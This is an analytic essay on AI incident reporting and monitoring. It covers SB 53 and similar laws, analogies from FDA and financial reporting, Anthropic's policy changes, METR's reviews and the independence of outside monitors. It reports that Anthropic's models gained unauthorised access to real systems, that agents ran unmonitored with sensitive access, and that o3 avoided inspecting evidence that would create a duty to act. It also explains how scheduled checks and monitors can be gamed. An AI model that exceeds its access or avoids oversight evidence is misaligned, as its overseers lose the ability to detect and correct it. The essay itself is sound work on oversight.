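The quarterly summaries might have covered the agents' behaviour even though the incident rule did not. The message board that the agents built in May was an early sign of risk, and OpenAI was large enough that it had to send these summaries to the state. But SB 53 does not define "internal use", so a company could argue that training and testing a model don't count. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether any of them mentioned the board.

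A duty to report only severe harm also misses the period when a warning would help most. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered some incidents that increased the risk of disaster without hurting anyone, including a critical failure of a developer's controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Pho's newspaper that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

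Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the break-in. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards".

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a revival of parts of the vetoed bill. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, state safety standards and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also have to undergo independent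 testing and verification while they train, develop and deploy their models.

These proposals would affect monitoring differently. A wider definition of an incident could make companies report a break-in like the one in July, but only after somebody had noticed it. Independent verification could find problems that a company's own staff had not looked for. California has already passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a public register of AI auditors, but the recommendation would make their checks compulsory.

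### What a scheduled report adds

Suppose 20 developers must report to a state, and four of them had a serious incident in the last quarter. Fifteen of the 20 examined their logs, including three of the four that had incidents, and those three found their incidents. The fourth was among the five developers that did not examine their logs.

Under an event-triggered rule, three of the 20 developers send the state a report. The other 17 send nothing, so the state can't distinguish the 12 that looked for problems and found none from the five that never looked.

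Now suppose every developer must report each quarter on what it examined and what it found. Three developers report incidents to the state, and 12 report that they found nothing. The other five must miss the deadline, admit they didn't look, or lie. Lying is riskier than staying silent, because all three states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

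Mandatory reporting schedules keep developers looking only if a developer that reports finding nothing must also state how much it checked. Otherwise, a developer that read no logs could truthfully report finding no incidents. The report should therefore include the same alert counts that an outside tester would need.

Public health officials have long used reports that no cases were found. In the World Health Organization's programme against polio, clinics report regularly on sudden limb weakness in children, even if they have seen no cases. Other illnesses also cause this weakness, at a fairly predictable rate, so a good surveillance system should find at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If a region finds fewer, officials suspect it is missing cases.

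Nobody knows the normal rate of incidents for an AI system, so a regulator could not copy this directly. It could instead ask a company's reviewers to search a set of records containing planted examples of misbehaviour, then see how many they find. If they found only two out of 20, finding nothing in the real logs would be weak evidence that those logs contained no misbehaviour.

The American laws require much less than this. Each quarter, developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the laws do not set a minimum number of assessments or list the figures a summary must contain. A developer that made no assessment in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to send. Its published framework must describe how it assesses these risks, so the state could ask whether it had followed its own plan. But the developer chose how much to promise in that plan.

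California also lets a developer replace the three-month interval with any other "reasonable schedule" if it tells the state in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to the change, which could prevent a developer that expects a bad quarter from moving to yearly summaries.

SB 53 also sets a reporting schedule inside the company. Large developers must let employees who handle safety risks raise serious concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the concerns and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share that concern with the person accused. The schedule makes it harder for directors to avoid learning of concerns, although they can still ignore them.

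A fixed schedule is slow when used alone. If a developer found a dangerous fault on 2 January and had to report only at the end of March, the state could wait almost three months to hear about it. Regulators can also require reports triggered by specific events, as the FDA does alongside its scheduled reports. Event-triggered reports get urgent news out faster, though scheduled reports are better for checking whether companies are looking for problems.

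### Late reports about devices and drugs

Medical device manufacturers in the United States generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. The FDA's database records when each manufacturer says it learned of the event and when the agency received the report, so researchers can measure the delay.

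*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

| When the FDA received the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 15.5% |

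About 14% of the reports were known to be late, and two-thirds of those arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. More reports had missing or invalid dates than were known to be late, so the true share of late reports could be much higher.

More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers. Similarly, most of the air monitors that went offline around pollution alerts were in a few cities. But a company that sells many devices files many reports, so it would have a large share of the late ones even if it were as punctual as everyone else. A regulator would also need each company's rate of late reporting to tell whether these three were late more often than the others.

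In *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration*, Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) found that companies' reporting seemed to vary with the circumstances. Drug companies have 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Of about 1.6 million such reports from January 2004 to June 2014, 160,383 (roughly 10%) missed the deadline, and 40,464 of the late reports involved a patient's death.

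Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than reports of other serious reactions, as we would expect if companies delayed out of fear or legal caution. Ma and colleagues suggest a more innocent explanation, that companies might spend longer checking reports of deaths, but they point out that the rules do not allow extra time for this. A company can send what it knows by the deadline and correct it later.

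Neither study shows that companies avoided finding out. A late report means that the company already knew about the event and was slow to report it, or at least slow to record that it had. Both studies also rely on the date the company says it learned of the event. A report can therefore look punctual if a manufacturer leaves a complaint unopened for a year and then reports it within 30 days of reading it. Complaints that nobody reads never enter the data.

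Nobody can yet carry out a similar study of AI incidents. SB 53 requires its reporting system to include four items: the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The list omits the date the developer discovered the incident and the date the first evidence reached its computers. New York and Illinois use the same list. Without these dates, a regulator can't distinguish a company that reported promptly from one that left an alert unread for six weeks.

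The reports are also closed to outside researchers. The public cannot get them through California's records law, although the state can share them with legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries from January 2027, but these will combine and anonymise the incidents. Everhart and colleagues could identify a cluster at three manufacturers only because the FDA publishes device reports with manufacturers' names.

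### Bad news on earnings day

Publicly traded companies must publish their results on a regular schedule, usually every quarter in the United States. Managers often know about a bad quarter before the results are due, so they can announce it early or wait.

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports on interviews and a survey of 401 financial executives. Some executives said they delayed bad news in the hope that things would improve before the next required report. Executives have reasons to hide such behaviour from researchers, so the admission is informative, but it doesn't show how common the delays are.

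*Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) uses share prices to test whether managers delay bad news. If managers let good news out as it arrives but let bad news build up, investors will already know much of the good news before it is officially announced, while more of the bad news will reach them all at once. Share prices should then react more strongly to bad news than to good, and the paper found that they did, both for dividend changes and for managers' earnings forecasts. This fits the idea that managers hold bad news back, though investors might also react more strongly to bad news for other reasons.

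*Voluntary Disclosure Incentives and Earnings Informativeness* (Roychowdhury and Sletten, 2012) tested the role of the schedule more directly by comparing how much of a quarter's news reached investors around the earnings announcement with how much reached them earlier. Suppose one company's shares rise by 10% over a good quarter and another's fall by 10% over a bad one. If the first company's managers announced the good news early and the second's stayed silent, only one percentage point of the rise might come around earnings day, compared with three points of the fall.

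The study found that earnings announcements carried a larger share of the news in bad quarters. The difference was greater where managers had stronger reasons to withhold bad news. This suggests that managers hold bad news back and that the earnings date forces them to release some of it.

But a company's earnings report has features that a quarterly AI summary lacks. Accounting rules determine which figures the company must calculate, so staff have to gather them even if no manager wants to see them. Outside accountants also check the annual figures. Investors notice a missed date immediately, and the share price often falls. If companies only had to publish a summary of "any assessment" of their finances, a manager who expected a loss could choose not to assess them.

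Even with a deadline, managers have some choice over when they report. *Timeliness of Reporting and the Stock Price Reaction to Earnings Announcements* (Chambers and Penman, 1984) found that results published earlier than expected tended to contain good news, and late ones bad news. An AI regulator that allows a reporting window of several weeks could expect the worst reports at the end of it. Timing would also be a warning sign that is easy to check, because a developer that usually files on the first day and suddenly waits until the last may be delaying bad news.

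### Box-ticking and trivial reports

Staff can meet a reporting deadline without learning much. A team could copy last quarter's summary, change the date and send it. It could also do three months of reviews in the last week, by which time a fault might already have harmed thousands of users. Asking for weekly counts of reviews would expose the late reviewing but not necessarily the copying.

Any published schedule lets a company prepare, as polluters did when they knew which days the monitors would run. If a developer must count alerts only on the last day of each quarter, it can arrange to have unusually few that day. Requiring figures for the whole quarter would prevent this. The regulator could also pick a few weeks at random after the quarter ends and ask for the underlying records.

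An outside auditor could do some of this checking. In Illinois, auditors will have access to whatever materials they reasonably need, and a developer may not tie an auditor's pay to the results. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. These rules should reduce the temptation that arose in China when local governments bought services from the firms that monitored their air.

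But the audit checks compliance only with the section of the law on the framework and the quarterly summaries, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would still examine incident monitoring if the company's framework promised it, and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. Yet nothing explicitly requires the auditor to search for incidents that the company should have found and reported.

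Harsh penalties can instead lead to too much reporting. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) models rules that require banks to report payments that might involve money laundering. A bank that fears a large fine for missing a suspicious payment has an incentive to report almost everything. Investigators then receive so many harmless reports that they struggle to find the important ones. In the model, raising the fine can therefore leave investigators knowing less, and charging banks a small fee for each report can help.

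An AI developer could respond the same way to a vague rule with large fines. If OpenAI sent a regulator every moderate alert about its coding agents, it would be hard to accuse the company of hiding anything. But the regulator would learn little from most of the alerts, since many have come from deliberate tests.

Everhart and colleagues' total for device reports averages about 3,600 a day, which would take about 300 hours to read at five minutes each. Only 13,587 of the reports involved deaths, or about 11 a day, which a small team could read closely. Regulators therefore need companies to label the severity of each incident. They also need to check some of the labels, because a company that wanted to avoid attention could describe a serious incident as a malfunction.

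### Who will read the reports?

For now, the number of AI reports should be manageable. If ten large developers each sent California a summary every three months, the state would receive 40 a year, and a few specialists could read them all and ask questions. Extending the requirement to 5,000 deployers would produce 20,000 summaries a year, and the regulator would need software to compare the figures and flag unusual ones.

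Regulators do not always use the records they have, as the EPA's tiny audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency showed. A company that learns nobody reads its reports has little reason to put much work into them, and a reporting duty can then take staff time away from monitoring.

In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. The office must review every critical safety incident that developers report, but SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for the review or specify what should happen next. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies how to sort incident information as one of the main decisions the state still has to make. It also calls for California to ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since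 joined the office, so it is gaining some expertise in the subject.

The EU has given its own regulators more definite duties. National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report about a high-risk system, according to Freshfields. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the central AI Office will handle some of the reports, including those about systems that run on a general-purpose model made by the same company. This should help when a fault affects users in many countries, because one office can see all the reports together.

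New York makes each large developer pay a share of the expenses of the office that supervises it. Developers must also register and renew their registration at least every two years. The office can make new rules about what developers report, so it could, without new legislation, require them to state how many alerts they received and how many they examined.

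## Can a company commit itself in advance to keep watching?

California's SB 53 and similar laws leave large developers to write their own monitoring plans, so the laws' effect depends largely on what a company promises and whether it keeps the promise in a bad quarter. A company precommits when it makes a binding decision about what to check, when, and who will do it, before anyone knows the results. Suppose a bank decides in January that two reviewers will read 500 chatbot conversations every Monday. If complaints are piling up in June, nobody has to decide whether to look that week. Skipping the review would require someone to cancel it, and a cancellation is easier to notice than a failure to schedule a review in the first place.

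Some people who avoid bad news would not want to bind themselves in advance. The investor in Karlsson and colleagues' model was better off waiting, and would have made the same choice a month earlier. Precommitment helps people who expect dread to influence them too much when it is time to look. It also helps when the person who makes the rule has different interests from the person who has to look. For example, a product manager may put off reading transcripts while customers are being harmed, but directors who care about those customers can require the manager to read them. A company that gains from not knowing will bind itself only if customers, insurers or a regulator make it worthwhile.

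### Evidence from personal goals and bank accounts

Nobody has tested advance commitments to monitor at an AI company. The closest experiments mostly concern people with a personal goal, such as losing weight. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 138 experiments, which had almost 20,000 participants in total. Some participants received a prompt or routine for tracking their progress. They checked it far more often than the others did (by about two standard deviations) and did better at reaching their goals (by 0.4 standard deviations). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a prompt or routine did better than about two-thirds of those without one. The benefit was larger when people wrote their results down or made them public.

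Most of these people presumably wanted to reach their goals, but a product team may not want to find the faults that a weekly review could uncover. The same routine would probably change the team's behaviour less.

With automatic alerts, nobody has to remember to check. Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Sending Out an SMS*, describe experiments in which large British banks automatically enrolled customers in text alerts about overdrafts. Alerts that arrived while customers could still avoid a charge cut the charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17% to 19%. Earlier warnings made no detectable further difference. Customers could have avoided over half of their overdrafts by using savings or a credit card, but the alerts saved them less than half of the money they could have saved. An alert at an AI company may likewise work best if it reaches someone who can act on it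 immediately, and even then many people will do nothing.

### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to a Risk Report on catastrophic risks every three to six months. Each report must cover all the company's released models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. It must also describe the evidence, the safeguards, and any noteworthy case in which practice departed from the previous report.

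The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound.

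A window of three to six months lets a company delay for a while a report it would rather not publish. Anthropic's second report came out in August 2026, about six months after the first. That timing was within the rules and doesn't show that the company was stalling.

The policy also describes an "eyes on everything" plan, under which Anthropic would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. That could bring review coverage of this work close to 100%. Anthropic sets out plans like this more fully in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments".

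Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its published safety plan, but it may not be able to fine Anthropic for breaking this policy, because Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the separate framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

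The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases checks on what a model can do rather than on a fixed schedule. Staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide, with a board committee overseeing them. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged doing so.

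In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. In later versions, the company promises regular tests but does not specify those intervals.

These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, and none sets the share of a deployed system's logs that someone must review each week. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company has fallen behind on its reviews.

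### Promises that changed before they were tested

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, narrowed the company's "ASL-3" security standard. Anthropic no longer had to protect a model against theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process its weights. The company treated such sophisticated insiders as a problem for a later, stricter standard. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard, which was stricter than its previous one, for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a company shouldn't quietly weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

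That change concerned security rather than monitoring, but a monitoring promise could fail in the same way. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out alone from recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

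Calvin also criticised this change, saying it abandoned a promise to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. GovAI, a research organisation, is more sympathetic in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

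GovAI's argument is strongest for promises that could make a company lose its place in the market, such as a promise to pause, and much weaker for monitoring. A developer that reads its logs every week pays for staff and computing power, but it doesn't have to stop work while its rivals catch up. Competition therefore gives Anthropic little reason to avoid a firm promise on monitoring.

The timing of a change doesn't prove bad faith, because a company may not discover that a rule is badly written until it tries to apply it. Anthropic has also changed its policy to add oversight. In April 2026, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But the company can change the policy quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic doesn't have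 to publish the new text until the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

It would help if a company had to publish any loosening of its rules at least six months before it took effect. The company could still repair a bad rule, but it couldn't escape a check that was about to fall due. The security change of May 2025, for example, would have taken effect too late to apply to Claude Opus 4.

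### What METR found in the full report

The policy requires an outside review if the public report has significant redactions and Anthropic has concluded that its models have crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can also request a review. In 2026, Anthropic brought in the evaluator METR while it still said its models were below the threshold.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Misaligned models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The three METR researchers relied only on the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards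 or training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If a company's checks would give a reassuring result whether the risk was high or low, carrying them out on time adds little. METR (2026) had already questioned the sensitivity of an earlier alignment assessment in March.

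Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though the examples didn't overturn the company's conclusion.

METR's other reviews also found gaps between the evidence and Anthropic's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise it. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

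Much can depend on a company's own judgement here, as the wording of the August report shows. AI can cross the policy's threshold by, among other ways, doubling the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version of the report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Under the policy, a company that resolves such uncertainty by choosing a figure below two can also avoid a compulsory review.

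METR's access has grown during the year. In September, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review of 20 October, which METR had taken on under earlier terms, but did neither. Anthropic announced a newer arrangement on 15 October. According to Akinai Kanehiro's Japanese news report (2026), it gives six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto the risk analyses they publish.

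Access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

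### Choosing what to promise

A useful commitment has to state how many conversations the company will review and how often. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 1,000. A random sample of 500 conversations has about a 39% chance of including at least one such answer. Four weekly samples of that size raise the chance to about 86%. If reviewers skip two of the four weeks, it falls to about 63%, so even a few missed checks can let a rare fault go unnoticed for much longer.

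Fixed dates make a missed check obvious, but they also let people prepare. A company that keeps complete logs can combine fixed and random timing. Reviewers could start every Monday, with software choosing conversations at random from the whole previous week. The product team would know when the review was coming but not which conversations it would cover.

The company can also decide in advance what a bad result will trigger. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts makes a pause the default. Such a rule won't work if the product team can raise the threshold for "severe" whenever alerts become inconvenient, so someone outside the team should approve changes to the threshold and keep a dated record of them.

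Reviewers should also come from outside the product team, since people are more reluctant to see results that reflect badly on them. Anthropic only partly follows this principle at the senior level, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with developing or deploying the models. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other developers.

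Sending the results to someone outside the company can help even before that person reads them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August because they were assembling a complete set for METR, an outside organisation, though they might eventually have found them without doing so.

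### What a missed check should cost

Even a company that wants to monitor its systems can fail to notice when the monitoring stops. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights a disclosure that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Neither case suggests that anyone was avoiding bad news. But an alarm that goes off when expected data doesn't arrive could have shortened both gaps, whatever their cause.

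Somebody also has to decide how to count the missing period. Suppose a deployer's chatbot handles the same number of sessions every week for 13 weeks. In ten of the weeks, it has 2 incidents per 10,000 sessions, and in the other three it has 10. The true average is:

(10 × 2 + 3 × 10) / 13 ≈ 3.85

If the company skips the three bad weeks and leaves them out of the average, it reports 2.0. If the rule counts each missed week as 10, the average returns to 3.85 and the company gains nothing by skipping. The match is exact because 10 happens to be the true figure for the bad weeks.

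| Treatment of the three bad weeks | Reported incidents per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| Company checks all of them | 3.85 |
| Company skips them and leaves them out | 2.0 |
| Company skips them and counts each as 10 | 3.85 |
| Company skips them and counts each as its highest recorded week | 2.0 |
| Company skips one, leaves it out and checks the other two | 3.33 |

The Acid Rain Program fills gaps with the highest recent reading, and the fourth row shows the danger of copying it too closely. A company that has never checked in a bad week has no high reading to use, so it would fill the gaps with 2. Someone needs to set the figure in advance, perhaps from the worst weeks of similar products. The last row shows why excusing even one missed check is risky, because a company can save that exemption for a bad week.

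The penalty figure also has to be high enough. If one of the bad weeks really had 25 incidents per 10,000 sessions, the true average would be 5.0. Skipping all three weeks at a penalty of 10 would still give a reported average of 3.85, so the company would gain from not looking. Raising the penalty to 25 would remove the advantage but would be harsh on a company that missed an ordinary week because its reviewer was ill. Even at a penalty of 10, one accidental gap in a good week would raise the average from 3.85 to 4.46.

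Because software can keep old conversations, the company could replace the penalty with the true figure once somebody had read the missing week's logs. A company that made an honest mistake would then only have to do some extra work. A company that deleted the logs or refused to open them would keep the penalty. The rule would still need a deadline, since customers could suffer while the company caught up.

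Even a well-chosen penalty matters only if the average has consequences. Suppose the company promises to commission an outside investigation whenever the average exceeds 3. Skipping the bad weeks would avoid the investigation if missed weeks didn't count, but would trigger it if each counted as 10.

### Can an outside monitor stay independent?

A company that hires an outside monitor may learn how to influence it. China's central government tried to prevent this when it reformed air monitoring in 2016. City officials had been spraying water near sensors, and some in Xi'an had stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. Private firms took over the stations, and the central government paid their operating costs so that cities could not use payment as leverage.

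But the cities could still give those firms contracts for other things. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found that the chance of a city awarding such a contract to its own monitor rose 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. The study roughly estimates that, in cities that signed these contracts, collusion undid 65% to 130% of any improvement in pollution from the reform. Officials also took fewer air-pollution enforcement actions against factories within 15 kilometres of a station, so the false readings probably made it easier to leave real polluters alone.

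*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports more encouraging results from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particle pollution. Independent measurements found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. The auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

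The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. But rechecking a sample of readings may explain why it worked better than the Chinese reform, because an auditor who expects somebody to repeat a reading is less able to sell a false one. An AI regulator could similarly ask a second evaluator to review some of the same logs.

An outside monitor may depend on an AI company more for access than for fees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He adds that METR is too close to the company, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants.

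Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers with family or romantic ties to anyone there. METR has also published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence against capture. But Gyges is right that the arrangement lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, or a law that required it, would let METR criticise the company without risking its access.

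### Would an AI monitor choose to look?

AI systems can review far more conversations than people can, and they have no careers to protect. OpenAI already uses AI models to monitor its coding agents. But a monitor that can select what to review can also skip material it should check.

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested whether AI models inspect safety evidence before launching a system, using 900 invented scenarios in areas such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one scored zero. Inspecting the evidence often lost the model 10 to 60 points. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

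The models inspected much more often when a fault would be more serious. For example, o3 inspected 15% of the time when the possible harm was negligible and 89% when it was high. The likelihood of a fault mattered much less. As the stated chance of a fault rose from 10% to 70%, inspection rose by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet, while Opus had little room to increase.

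The scoring system shows how much they should have responded. Suppose every fault would make the launch fail. A model that finds a fault can cancel the launch and avoid losing 150 points. If p is the chance of a fault and c is the fee, inspecting is worth:

150p − c

When the chance of a fault is 10%, inspecting saves 15 points on average before the fee, which justifies a fee of 0 or 10 points but not 30 or 60. When the chance is 70%, inspecting saves 105 points on average, which justifies all four fees. A model that maximised its score would therefore have inspected at half of the fee levels in the first case and at all of them in the second. Three of the models increased their inspections much less than this.

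Still, the models generally inspected more when a fault was more likely, so this is not an ostrich effect. The one small exception was o3, which inspected slightly less at a 70% chance of a fault than at 40%.

A second experiment on 50 scenarios tested whether models inspect less when knowing about a fault would create a duty to act. All four models inspected every time when the evidence was free and created no duty. A fee of 60 points cut inspection to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. When inspection was free but finding a fault would create a duty to fix it and might delay or cancel the launch, o3 inspected only 40% of the time. With the duty but without the threat of cancellation, it inspected 86% of the time. Opus and GPT-5.5 inspected every time under both conditions. So o3 behaved somewhat like a company that avoids findings that could hurt it, and the others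 mostly did not.

These models made launch decisions in written scenarios rather than reading real logs, and their developers have since released stronger models. The results still suggest that a company shouldn't give an AI monitor a tight budget and let it decide which logs are worth opening, or reward it for on-time product launches.

Anthropic's first scan for incidents relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and it missed the set that contained the January incident. The second scan first checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. It found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.
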